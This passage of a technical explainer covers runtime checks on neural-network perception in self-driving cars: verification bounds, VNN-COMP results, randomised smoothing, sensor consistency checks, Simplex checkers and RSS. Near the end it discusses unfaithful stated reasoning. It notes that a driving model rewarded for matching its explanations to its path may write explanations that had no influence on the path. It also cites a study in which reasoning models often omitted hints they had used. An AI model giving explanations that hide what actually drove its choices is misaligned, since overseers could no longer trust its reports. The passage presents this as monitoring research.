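Substituting this into the margin gives

m ≥ 2a − b − 0.375 · (a + b − 1.1) − 0.7 = 1.625a − 1.375b − 0.2875,

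which is at least 0.05. That is enough for a proof, because the formula keeps track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same a. CROWN (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) both work in this way. They put one line above and one below every undecided neuron and trace the resulting formula back to the inputs.

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The program first applies bound propagation to the whole problem. If the result is inconclusive, it splits one neuron and bounds each half separately, discarding any half whose margin must be positive. It stops when it has discarded everything or found an input that really does change the answer. These are the lower bounds on the margin in the example:

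| Inputs can move by | Interval bounds | Straight-line bounds | Splitting h₂ (the true minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.35 | −0.1 |

No method can prove stability in the last row, because the network's answer changes at a = 0.7 and b = 0.8. The prediction's true radius is about 0.267. Interval bounds can prove stability up to a radius of 0.18, and straight-line bounds up to about 0.21.

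### What current tools can prove

The best public measure of the tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every entry on hardware of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of tasks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

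Progress is clearest on one of the field's standard tests, which uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task.

The 94 percent depends on which tasks people submitted, and many of the networks are tiny, so it is not an estimate for camera networks in cars. One set of tasks uses two networks, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, that sort photographs into 100 classes. Its designers had removed the images for which a basic method could already prove the result. The competition's winner settled 160 of the set's 200 tasks within 100 seconds each. The photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, and a high-definition camera frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels. The largest network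 in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let only a single pixel change.

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to prove things about. These are results for three such networks, which Kaulen contributed to the competition after testing each on 10,000 images:

| Images and permitted change | Correct | Correct and proved stable | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
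|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Photographs in 10 classes, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Photographs in 200 classes, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of the ten-class photographs correctly, so making a network provably stable greatly reduces its accuracy. An engineer would have to accept more mistakes from a pedestrian detector to get proofs about its correct predictions.

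The verifiers themselves contain bugs. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. The winner had one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early version of another tool had 955. Vibecheck settled 3,108 tasks to come second and had no such answers, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

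Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while the network in a car computes with rounded numbers. A proof with a margin of 0.05 will normally still hold despite this difference, but one with a margin of a few billionths may not.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found a way to get a guarantee without analysing the weights at all. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, they add random noise to many copies of an image, classify every copy and output the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then that answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

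R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This certified radius uses the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose that σ is 0.25 and the network labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "pole". Then p is at least 98.9 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. In a normal distribution, that probability corresponds to 2.29 standard deviations above the mean, so R is about 2.29 × 0.25, or 0.57. The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the images that the network labels "pole" lie on one side of a flat boundary at distance R from the original image. The network would label exactly half of the noisy copies of an image on that boundary "pole", and most of the copies of any image less than R from the original.

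Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network was both correct and provably stable at a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of test images. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent in 2022 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. Both results apply to the smoothed classifier, so a car would have to act on the network's majority answer over many noisy copies of the image, not on a single pass.

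Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds. A car could use far fewer and accept a smaller radius. If all 100 of 100 copies agree, p is at least 93.3 percent at the same confidence, and the radius is 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ if all 100,000 agree. A thousandth of the computation gives about 40 percent of the largest radius possible with 100,000 copies. A hundred passes per frame is still twice as many as Jaeger and colleagues used in their dropout tests.

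### The radius as a runtime monitor

A car could compute the radius for each live frame and reject the prediction if the radius is too small. With branch and bound, the program searches for the limit by testing one radius, then a smaller one if the proof fails or a larger one if it succeeds. Elsaleh and colleagues speed this up by reusing results from earlier tests. If a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible within a radius of 0.2, it is also impossible within 0.1, so the program doesn't have to examine it again. Their method made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

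The radius contains information that the confidence score lacks. In the worked example, moving both inputs by r in the worst directions lowers the margin by 3r, so the radius is 0.8 / 3. If another frame had the same margin of 0.8 but the network were twice as sensitive there, its radius would be half as large. Softmax would give both frames the same confidence, but the second frame's smaller radius would show that its prediction is more fragile.

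A monitor that accepted only proved predictions would raise many false alarms. Kaulen's first network classified 83.5 percent of the images correctly, and 66.0 percent were both classified correctly and proved stable. The monitor would therefore reject 21 percent of the correct predictions, even with up to 17 minutes of computation per image. A car processing ten frames a second has a tenth of a second per image, and proof methods that need less computation would leave more predictions unproved. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition that uses bound propagation without splitting, proved 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982. A monitor built on it would reject many stable predictions because it could not prove them stable in the time available.

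### Wrong answers with valid proofs

Suppose the frame in the worked example does contain a pedestrian, and the network has missed her. The arithmetic is unchanged, because it never uses the ground truth. The proof now shows that the network would also miss her in every frame within 0.25 of this one. A network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would have an unlimited radius on all of them.

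A small radius can still reveal a wrong prediction when the input lies close to the boundary between two answers. But when a network misses a pedestrian with high confidence, the input is usually far from that boundary, so checking the radius misses largely the same errors as checking the confidence score.

The neighbourhood is also a poor model of how images change on a road. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values. Brightening all of them by a third of the smallest step in an image file uses up the radius of 0.5 in Cohen and colleagues' result. Fog that changes the values by an average of 10 percent of their range moves the image at least 77 times as far. A new object, such as a tyre on the road, changes its few pixels by much more than 2/255. Enlarging the neighbourhood doesn't solve this. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a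 neighbourhood large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could produce, and a network can't be expected to behave well on those.

Researchers can't prove that a detector is right without a formal specification of a pedestrian, so they prove properties they can specify. The competition includes a simplified detector, and the property to prove is that it still places at least one box on the same object after small changes to the image. This is useful for objects the detector has found but doesn't apply to those it has missed.

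### Proofs about fog, night and low sun

One reply to the objection about pixel distance is to prove stability over realistic changes, such as a change in brightness or a slight rotation of the camera. Such a change affects all the pixels together, so a single number describes it. In the worked example, brightening the image by t means adding t to both a and b. The answer stays "no pedestrian" for any t between −0.8 and 0.9, although independent changes of 0.267 to a and b are enough to overturn it. Restricting the set to realistic images can therefore make it possible to prove stability under much larger changes.

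Proofs about camera movement are still far from covering the movement that occurs in driving. One set of tasks in VNN-COMP concerns networks that recognise indoor objects while the camera moves or turns slightly. The permitted movements, around a hundredth of a millimetre and a few ten-thousandths of a degree, are far smaller than the vibration of a car.

Ghalan and colleagues worked with much larger changes. They trained four networks to steer a car at a steady 20 mph in the CARLA simulator, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other also from fog, night and low sun. The networks are small for this purpose, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, because larger networks are harder to verify.

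At regular positions along the route, they rendered the same view twice, once clear and once in, say, fog. They then considered every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier handled one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. It split the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound how far the steering could move from its value on the clear frame. The car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane, which a steering error of 0.84 degrees was calculated to use up in 1.85 seconds. A network was certified for a condition if its average steering deviation along the route could not exceed 0.84 degrees, even when the fog's strength varied from one position to the next.

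They also drove each network in the simulator under the full-strength conditions:

| Network and road | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, highway | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Mixed-trained, highway | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Clear-trained, arterial | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
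| Mixed-trained, arterial | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The car left its lane in five of the 12 cases, and the researchers certified none of these. They certified five of the other seven. This is encouraging, and each case took only a few minutes on one graphics processor. But the highway results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the 1.85 seconds by observing when cars on that highway began to leave their lane. On the arterial road, where they kept the same value, the proof matched the drive in four of six cases.

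The use of an average is a more serious weakness. A car that steers too far left for half the route and too far right for the other half has an average deviation of zero. On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average deviation was only 69 percent of the limit in full-strength fog and 37 percent in full-strength low sun, yet the car left its lane on every lap in both. Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, at which the average rises to 101 and 187 percent of the limit. But the car was driving in the full-strength conditions, so the intermediate ones can't be why it left the lane. A local error hidden by the average seems more likely. Similarly, the mixed-trained network got its certificate on the arterial road for low sun, where the car used all of its 2.19 feet of room, but not for night, where it used only 1.00 foot.

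The researchers used an average because the method rejected networks that drove well when they tested the single worst frame instead. The resulting proof covers a whole route and does not establish whether any one steering command is safe.

The proof also assumes that the network responds to a half-and-half blend of a clear and a foggy image as it would to fog of half the density, which may not be true. Before choosing blends, Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulated fog. They had to leave out rain because its random streaks can't be represented as a blend of two fixed images. The verified positions are about 14 metres apart, and the proof does not cover the road between them. It also compares the network's steering in fog with its own steering on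 the clear frame, so if that steering is wrong, the proof shows only that fog wouldn't change it much.

### Narrow properties of the output

Another reply is to verify requirements that engineers can define, since nobody can define a pedestrian. The aircraft networks are the classic example. Their five inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so "directly ahead and approaching" can be written as a set of ranges. One of the original properties is that a network must never output "clear of conflict" in that situation. A proof of this property shows that the network is correct in this one respect for every input in those ranges.

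Some components of a car also have inputs of this kind. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, describe a network that chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. It receives up to ten boxes from a detector, and if the detector has found only eight vehicles, the last two places are empty. The network must never choose an empty place, so their tool searches for any combination of boxes that would make it do so. A line of ordinary code could also catch this error while the car is driving, but the car would then need a fallback, whereas a proof in advance rules the error out.

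A camera network has no such convenient inputs. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes an early attempt by Cheng and colleagues to get around this for a network that Audi had developed to choose a car's next waypoint from camera images. They wanted to prove that it would never steer far left when the road bends right. Since "the road bends right" can't be written as a condition on pixels, they trained a small second network to recognise such bends from the values in the first network's late layers. They then verified only the layers after that point, checking whether any combination of late-layer values could make the second network detect a right bend while the first steered far left.

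Allowing every possible image produced useless counterexamples, such as pictures without any texture. The researchers therefore recorded the range of each late-layer value on the training images, and sometimes the differences between neighbouring values, and limited the proof to those ranges. In the car, an activation monitor must check that each new frame stays within them. If it does, the proof applies to that frame. This check is the only extra work, so the method is far more practical for live use than computing a new radius ten times a second.

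The proof succeeded for "never far left", using data from one section of a German motorway. It failed for the more demanding property that the network never steers straight ahead when the road bends right, and the researchers suspected that the network could violate this property. Even the successful proof doesn't cover frames in which the second network fails to recognise a bend. For some properties, the researchers could not train a usable second network. Their attempt to recognise vehicles in the adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had already discarded information irrelevant to choosing a waypoint.

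## Checking a prediction against other evidence

Consistency checks compare a prediction with evidence the model didn't have or didn't use: a second sensor, earlier and later frames, a map, or limits on how large objects can be and how fast they can move. When a network misses a pedestrian with high confidence, checks based on its own scores, weights or internal values usually don't catch the error, but a lidar measurement of something solid in the lane can.

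### Rules that a correct prediction must satisfy

| Evidence | Rule | An error it catches | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | Every lidar object in the camera's view must overlap a camera detection | The camera detector misses a pedestrian in glare | Fog hides her from both sensors |
| Neighbouring frames | An object in the frames before and after must also be in this one | A car vanishes for one frame | The detector misses the car in every frame |
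| Map | The detector must report a traffic light wherever the map has one | The detector misses the light | The detector finds the light but gets its colour wrong |
| Physical limits | A pedestrian can't move faster than 12 m/s | The tracker confuses two people, so one seems to jump 3 metres in a tenth of a second | The detector labels a shadow moving at walking pace a pedestrian |

When a prediction breaks a rule, the error may be in the evidence rather than the prediction. If the city has removed a traffic light since the last map update, the map rule rejects the correct prediction that there is no light. Checking against later frames also adds a delay. The car can't detect that an object has vanished for only one frame until the next frame arrives, a tenth of a second later.

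Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned rules like these into short programs. A model assertion reads the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns zero if it finds no problem, or a higher number for a more serious one. Their simplest example goes through the lidar detector's boxes and counts those that overlap no camera box. (This version can't flag an object that only the camera detects, because it never goes through the camera's boxes in turn.)

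"Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models" tests six assertions, which are rules that flag likely errors in a model's output. None is longer than 60 lines of code, and 50 randomly chosen alarms from each were checked by hand. The model's output was wrong in 98 percent of the alarms from the rule that lidar and camera detections must agree, 96 percent of those for objects that briefly vanished, and 88 percent of those for objects that appeared only briefly. It was wrong in all of the checked alarms from a medical rule that a diagnosis from a heart recording must not switch back and forth within 30 seconds. Some of the errors in street video had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a confidence threshold would have accepted them.

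These percentages depend heavily on how often the models were wrong. In the driving test, the camera detector scored only 10.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection quality, so when its output disagreed with the lidar, the detector was usually wrong. If a rule catches half of all wrong frames and also flags one correct frame in 1,000, 98 percent of its alarms are real when the detector gets 10 percent of frames wrong, but only a third are real when it gets 0.1 percent wrong. The percentages also don't show how many errors the assertions missed.

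Yang and Wang's monitor requires a detector to detect nearby pedestrians steadily. They counted a failure whenever the detector's output broke this same requirement. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, which shows that it applies its rule well without the ground truth, but not what share of dangerous errors the rule covers. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated runs, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate has an upper limit of 3.6 percent of runs. It used less than 0.1 percent of the detector's computing time.

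### Working out which module is wrong

When the lidar and the camera disagree, a single test can't show which of them is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combined the results of many tests to find out. They used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which produces separate lists of obstacles from lidar, camera and radar and then a fused list.

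They compared every pair of lists, which makes six pairs, and ran three tests on each:

- the two lists must contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both sensors can see;
- matching obstacles must be less than 2.5 metres apart;
- matching obstacles must have the same label.

Each test catches some errors that the other misses. If the camera misses a pedestrian and the lidar misses a cyclist elsewhere, both lists have the same length, so the count test passes. But the program matches the pedestrian with the cyclist, and the distance test fails if they are at least 2.5 metres apart.

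One way to identify faults is to find the smallest set that would explain all the test results. If the lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the simplest explanation is a camera fault, but this is wrong if the lidar and radar have both missed an object that the camera detected. Antonante and colleagues also trained a factor graph, a probabilistic model that finds the most likely combination of faults and can treat a failed test as a false alarm.

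In simulated scenarios, such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, the factor graph correctly classified 93.3 percent of possible faults as present or absent, and 96.7 percent of those in the lists of obstacles. But most possible faults are absent at any given moment, so accuracy can be high even when the factor graph misses many actual faults. Antonante and colleagues report a recall of 67 percent, meaning it missed about a third of the faults. Of the faults it reported, 85 percent were real.

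A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right about whether anything was wrong 89 percent of the time. The factor graph was right 77 percent of the time, because it sometimes dismissed a failed test when there was a real fault. A car that only has to decide whether to slow down could use the simpler rule, but engineers need the factor graph's diagnosis to repair the right module.

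The number of faults the method is guaranteed to identify depends on how the tests behave. If a test always fails when anything it compares is wrong, the method can correctly identify any combination of up to five faults. If a test may pass when everything it compares is wrong, the limit is three faults. Under a still weaker assumption about the tests, the method can't guarantee identifying even one.

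An extra simulation shows how the tests can miss a failure when sensors make the same error. A deer crossed the road ahead of the car, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. This disagreement raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and at 8.43 m/s the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres both the lidar and the camera missed it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped. The alarm resumed when the deer re-entered the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest using earlier frames to fix this, because an object that has merely left one sensor's view probably still exists.

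Many disagreements don't affect the drive. If the lidar and camera disagree about a parked car behind a fence, the planned path may be equally safe either way. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a method that builds plausible alternatives to the perceived scene and estimates how much more dangerous the current plan would be in them. This should reduce unnecessary reactions, but the method was slow because it runs a forecasting network repeatedly.

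### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose each of two channels misses one object in 10,000, and the car overlooks an object only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the chance of a joint miss is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million.

Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses comes from causes that make both fail together. Writing p for the miss rate of one channel,

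chance that both miss = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)².

With β = 1 percent, the first term is one in a million and the second is about one in 100 million, so the rare common causes account for nearly all the joint misses.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 object in 100 million |
| 0.01 percent | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 percent | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
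| 60 percent | 1 in 17,000 |

Independence would also make testing far cheaper. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames to show directly that a perception system is safe enough. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's output in 2019.

Their formulas show how far redundancy could reduce the test data needed. By the rule of three, demonstrating a joint miss rate below one in 100 million takes about 300 million objects without a joint miss. If the two channels are independent, it is enough to show that each misses fewer than one object in 10,000, which takes about 37,000 objects per channel, or roughly 4,000 times less data in total.

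But someone still has to show that the channels are independent. To keep the joint rate near one in 50 million, no more than 0.01 percent of misses can have a common cause. Confirming this by the rule of three would take 30,000 misses by one channel, with the other channel missing none of the same objects. At one miss per 10,000 objects, collecting them would again take 300 million objects. Without other evidence of independence, such as an analysis of the sensors' physics, redundancy doesn't avoid the need for this much testing.

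### How often networks and sensors fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of separate networks correlate. They trained image classifiers with increasingly different training data, designs and starting weights. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the networks fail on exactly the same images.

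For rare errors, this coefficient nearly equals the share of one network's errors that the other also makes. If it were 0.60 for the two channels above, they would be in the last row of the table, and adding the second channel would remove only about 40 percent of the misses. The 0.60 value comes from small pictures of letters, digits and everyday objects, so the value for road scenes could be quite different. Still, it shows that we can't assume networks make independent errors just because they were trained separately. Shared errors also limit what an ensemble can catch.

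Networks can fail together without sharing a defect, because some scenes are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of pedestrians are hard to see, and each of two networks misses 0.5 percent of them and about 0.005 percent of everyone else. Each network then misses about one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. Even if the networks fail independently on any given pedestrian, both miss about one in 4 million, which is 25 times the rate predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Nearly all the pedestrians missed by both networks are hard to see.

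Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to make different mistakes. This brought the average correlation between their errors down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving the networks different input data reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not by enough to give the savings that independent errors would allow. To imitate separate sensors, they projected three-dimensional digits onto flat images from up to five directions. Several views of one shape are a poor substitute for a camera and a radar, which measure different physical properties.

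Different sensors have different weaknesses. According to *Roadmap on Signal Processing for Next Generation Measurement Systems* (2021), radar is the least affected by atmospheric conditions and accurately measures distance and speed towards or away from the car, but its sideways and vertical accuracy is about ten times worse than that of cameras and lidar. Cameras and lidar depend on light, so dense fog can impair both while radar still works.

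Some faults affect all the sensors or the way the car combines their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and calibration faults, in which the car's record of a sensor's position or direction is wrong. If a camera has turned by one degree, an object 40 metres away appears about 70 centimetres to one side. That error can put a pedestrian in the wrong lane, even though each sensor seems to work normally when checked by itself.

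*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that merging camera, radar and lidar data into one model of the surroundings gives a car overlapping sensors but no independent channels. It proposes two channels that could each support safe driving alone, for instance one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. The car could then compare two complete results, although a shared clock, power supply or set of training labels could still make both wrong.

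### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras, while Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar. Elon Musk argued in August 2025 that the extra sensors make driving less safe, because the car's software has to select which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict. Supporters of the camera-only approach add that people drive by sight, and that cheap sensors let a company put more cars on the road and collect more training data.

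Camera and lidar channels can disagree about whether there is an obstacle. Suppose each misses one object in 10,000 and reports a phantom obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres. A car that brakes when either reports an obstacle misses far fewer objects, but it brakes for phantoms about every 500 kilometres. If it brakes only when both report one, it rarely brakes for phantoms but misses about one object in 5,000. Radar in particular can mistake harmless metal for an obstacle, and *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* gives the example of large metal plates on the road.

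Removing a car's lidar leaves the camera's errors in place and removes evidence of them. A car with both sensors can still rely on the camera in most disagreements but slow down when the lidar detects something solid in its path. Comparing images from several cameras can reveal mud on one lens, but fog and darkness affect all of them, and usually the same network processes all their images. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust concerns these shared causes of error.

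Crash records can't yet settle the dispute over lidar and radar. Waymo's cars drive without a human in selected cities, while a human supervises most driving with FSD, so a difference in crash rates could come from the supervision or the roads rather than the sensors. A fairer test would be to train two versions of one system, one with lidar and radar and one without, and count the objects each misses on the same drives.

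There seems to be a strong case for using a second kind of sensor to check individual predictions, even if cameras alone turn out to be good enough for driving. Lidar measures distance without a neural network, so engineers can use it to build a simple check and prove properties of that check. A distance estimated from camera images usually comes from another trained network, which must also be checked.

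### A simple component that can overrule the model

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a complex controller that normally drives, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that decides when to switch between them. Engineers also call the complex controller the doer and the monitor the checker. The checker doesn't have to determine the best action, only whether the proposed one is still safe. It has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover, which for a car usually means while there is enough room to stop before an obstacle.

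Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a monitor for a small wheeled rover that drives along corridors. A neural network chooses the rover's speed and direction. The monitor reads the lidar distances ahead and at 45 degrees to each side, and compares them with three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s. If anything enters the inner zone, the rover stops until a human operator allows it to continue.

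When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle (100 milliseconds). They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The network and the monitor run in separate virtual machines on one computer, so a crash or break-in on the network's side should not disable the monitor.

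The network and the monitor are otherwise separate, but the network steers using the same three lidar distances as the monitor, so a lidar fault would affect both. The side zones were kept small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues could accept small zones because the network by itself never commands more than 1 m/s.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, applied the idea to a car in the CARLA simulator. The complex part is TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. The checker finds obstacles by grouping lidar points with a conventional algorithm, for which earlier work had derived a guarantee. An obstacle at distance x is certain to be detected if its height is at least

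k·x + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the checker is certain to detect anything at least half a metre tall within 20 metres. The car then has to drive slowly enough to stop in that distance. At a deceleration of 7 m/s² this allows about 60 km/h, ignoring delays.

The checker intervenes when it finds a critical obstacle that the driving model has missed. An earlier version of the design, Perception Simplex, brakes to a full stop for any such obstacle nearby, even one in an adjacent lane. The new version uses the driving model's lane detections to decide how to respond. It brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

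To test both versions, the researchers recorded the model's driving on an empty road and replayed those commands with an obstacle present, as if the model had missed it. They ran each combination ten times:

| | Driving model alone | Perception Simplex | Checker with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
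| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

No car with a checker completed the route when the obstacle was in its lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. In a separate simulator, the checker could report the missed obstacle to the planner instead of braking at once, and the planner found a path around it in 29 of 39 runs.

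The guarantee holds only if every sensor works and all obstacles are stationary or moving away, which excludes a pedestrian crossing the road. The tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic. Since the researchers created every missed obstacle themselves, the results show what happens after a miss but not how often the checker would fail to catch a real one.

Using lane detections also gives the checker a way to inherit the model's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues allow it because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's outputs, and they give a formula for what happens when both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone makes the car's action unsafe, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the checker. The total risk is then

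f₁ + f₂·f₃·(1 − f₁),

compared with f₁ for Perception Simplex. With invented values of 10, 90 and 50 percent, the risk rises from 10 to about 50 percent. The model alone would have a risk of 91 percent. Bansal and colleagues place this double failure outside their guarantee. But TransFuser++ computes its lanes and obstacles from shared internal layers, so one bad image could plausibly corrupt both.

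### Safe distances as a rule for plans

A checker that allows for moving traffic needs assumptions about what other drivers will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into formulas. The formulas cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action. Under RSS, a plan that breaks any of them is unsafe, whichever model produced it.

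For a car following another in its lane, the minimum distance is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the car's speed and u the speed of the vehicle ahead, ρ is the car's response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, b the braking it will at least apply afterwards, and B the hardest braking expected of the vehicle ahead. The formula covers the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can just as the following car is accelerating.

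Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the car is only 30 metres behind, RSS requires it to brake until the gap is safe again. This distance depends strongly on the chosen values. Raising b from 4 to 6 reduces it to 22 metres, so a manufacturer can make the rule much less demanding by assuming that its car brakes harder.

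RSS checks the car's plan and assumes the car's perception is correct. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 15 m/s but the car estimates 20 m/s, the true minimum gap is 51 metres, and RSS accepts a gap that is 11 metres too short. If the detector misses the vehicle entirely, RSS has nothing to put into its formula and accepts any speed. A car using RSS therefore needs an independent check on the objects and speeds that RSS takes as input.

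### End-to-end models and stated reasons

Checking the plan is especially useful for an end-to-end model, because the check needs only the proposed path or commands and an independent list of obstacles. Bansal and colleagues' checker does this with TransFuser++. But the model's design doesn't let it accept "there is an obstacle here" as an instruction and plan again, so the checker can only override a plan it rejects.

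TransFuser++ also outputs object boxes, lanes and a description of the scene, which engineers can compare with its path. If the path runs through a car the model has detected, at least one of the two is wrong. But the boxes and the path come from the same internal layers, so a pedestrian missing from those layers will be missing from both, and the comparison won't reveal the error. Agreement also doesn't show that the model used the boxes to choose the path. Engineers get better evidence by comparing each output with that of a sensor or algorithm that doesn't depend on the model.

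Vision-language-action models turn camera images and text into both words and a driving path, so a monitor can check the words too. If a model writes "slowing for a pedestrian at the kerb" before it produces its path, the monitor can check whether the path slows down and whether the lidar shows anything at the kerb. These checks would catch a path that speeds up or an invented pedestrian. They would not catch the error if the model writes "the road is clear, continuing", its path continues, and the lidar has also missed a pedestrian.

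NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that states its reasoning and gets a reward during training when its path matches that reasoning. This should make the explanations more useful to engineers, but it may also make comparing the path with the reasoning a weaker check. A model can earn the reward by learning to write an explanation that fits the path, even if the explanation had no influence on the choice of path.

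Research on text models gives reason to doubt that a model's stated reasoning reveals what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into questions. In cases where the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Driving models differ in their training and outputs, so these percentages don't apply to them.

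Engineers can test a driving model more directly by changing its inputs. If the model's written reasoning gives a pedestrian as the reason for slowing, they can remove her from the recorded images and run the model again. If the planned speed still drops, she was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. They can also replace the written reasoning with "the road is clear" and see whether the planned path changes. Each test needs at least one more run of a large model, so these tests are better suited to development than to checks made ten times a second.

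## What the car does with a rejected prediction, and what false alarms cost

Rejecting a prediction helps only if the car has a safer action available, called a fallback, and enough time to carry it out. Every fallback causes some disruption, such as a delay or a blocked lane, and a false alarm causes that disruption without any benefit.

### Fallbacks and the time they need

If a car travelling at 50 km/h rejects the prediction that its lane is clear, it has roughly five options. The braking times below assume a gentle deceleration of 3 m/s².

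| Fallback | Time needed | Cost after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Use another channel, such as lidar instead of the camera | About 0.1 seconds, one sensor cycle | Almost none |
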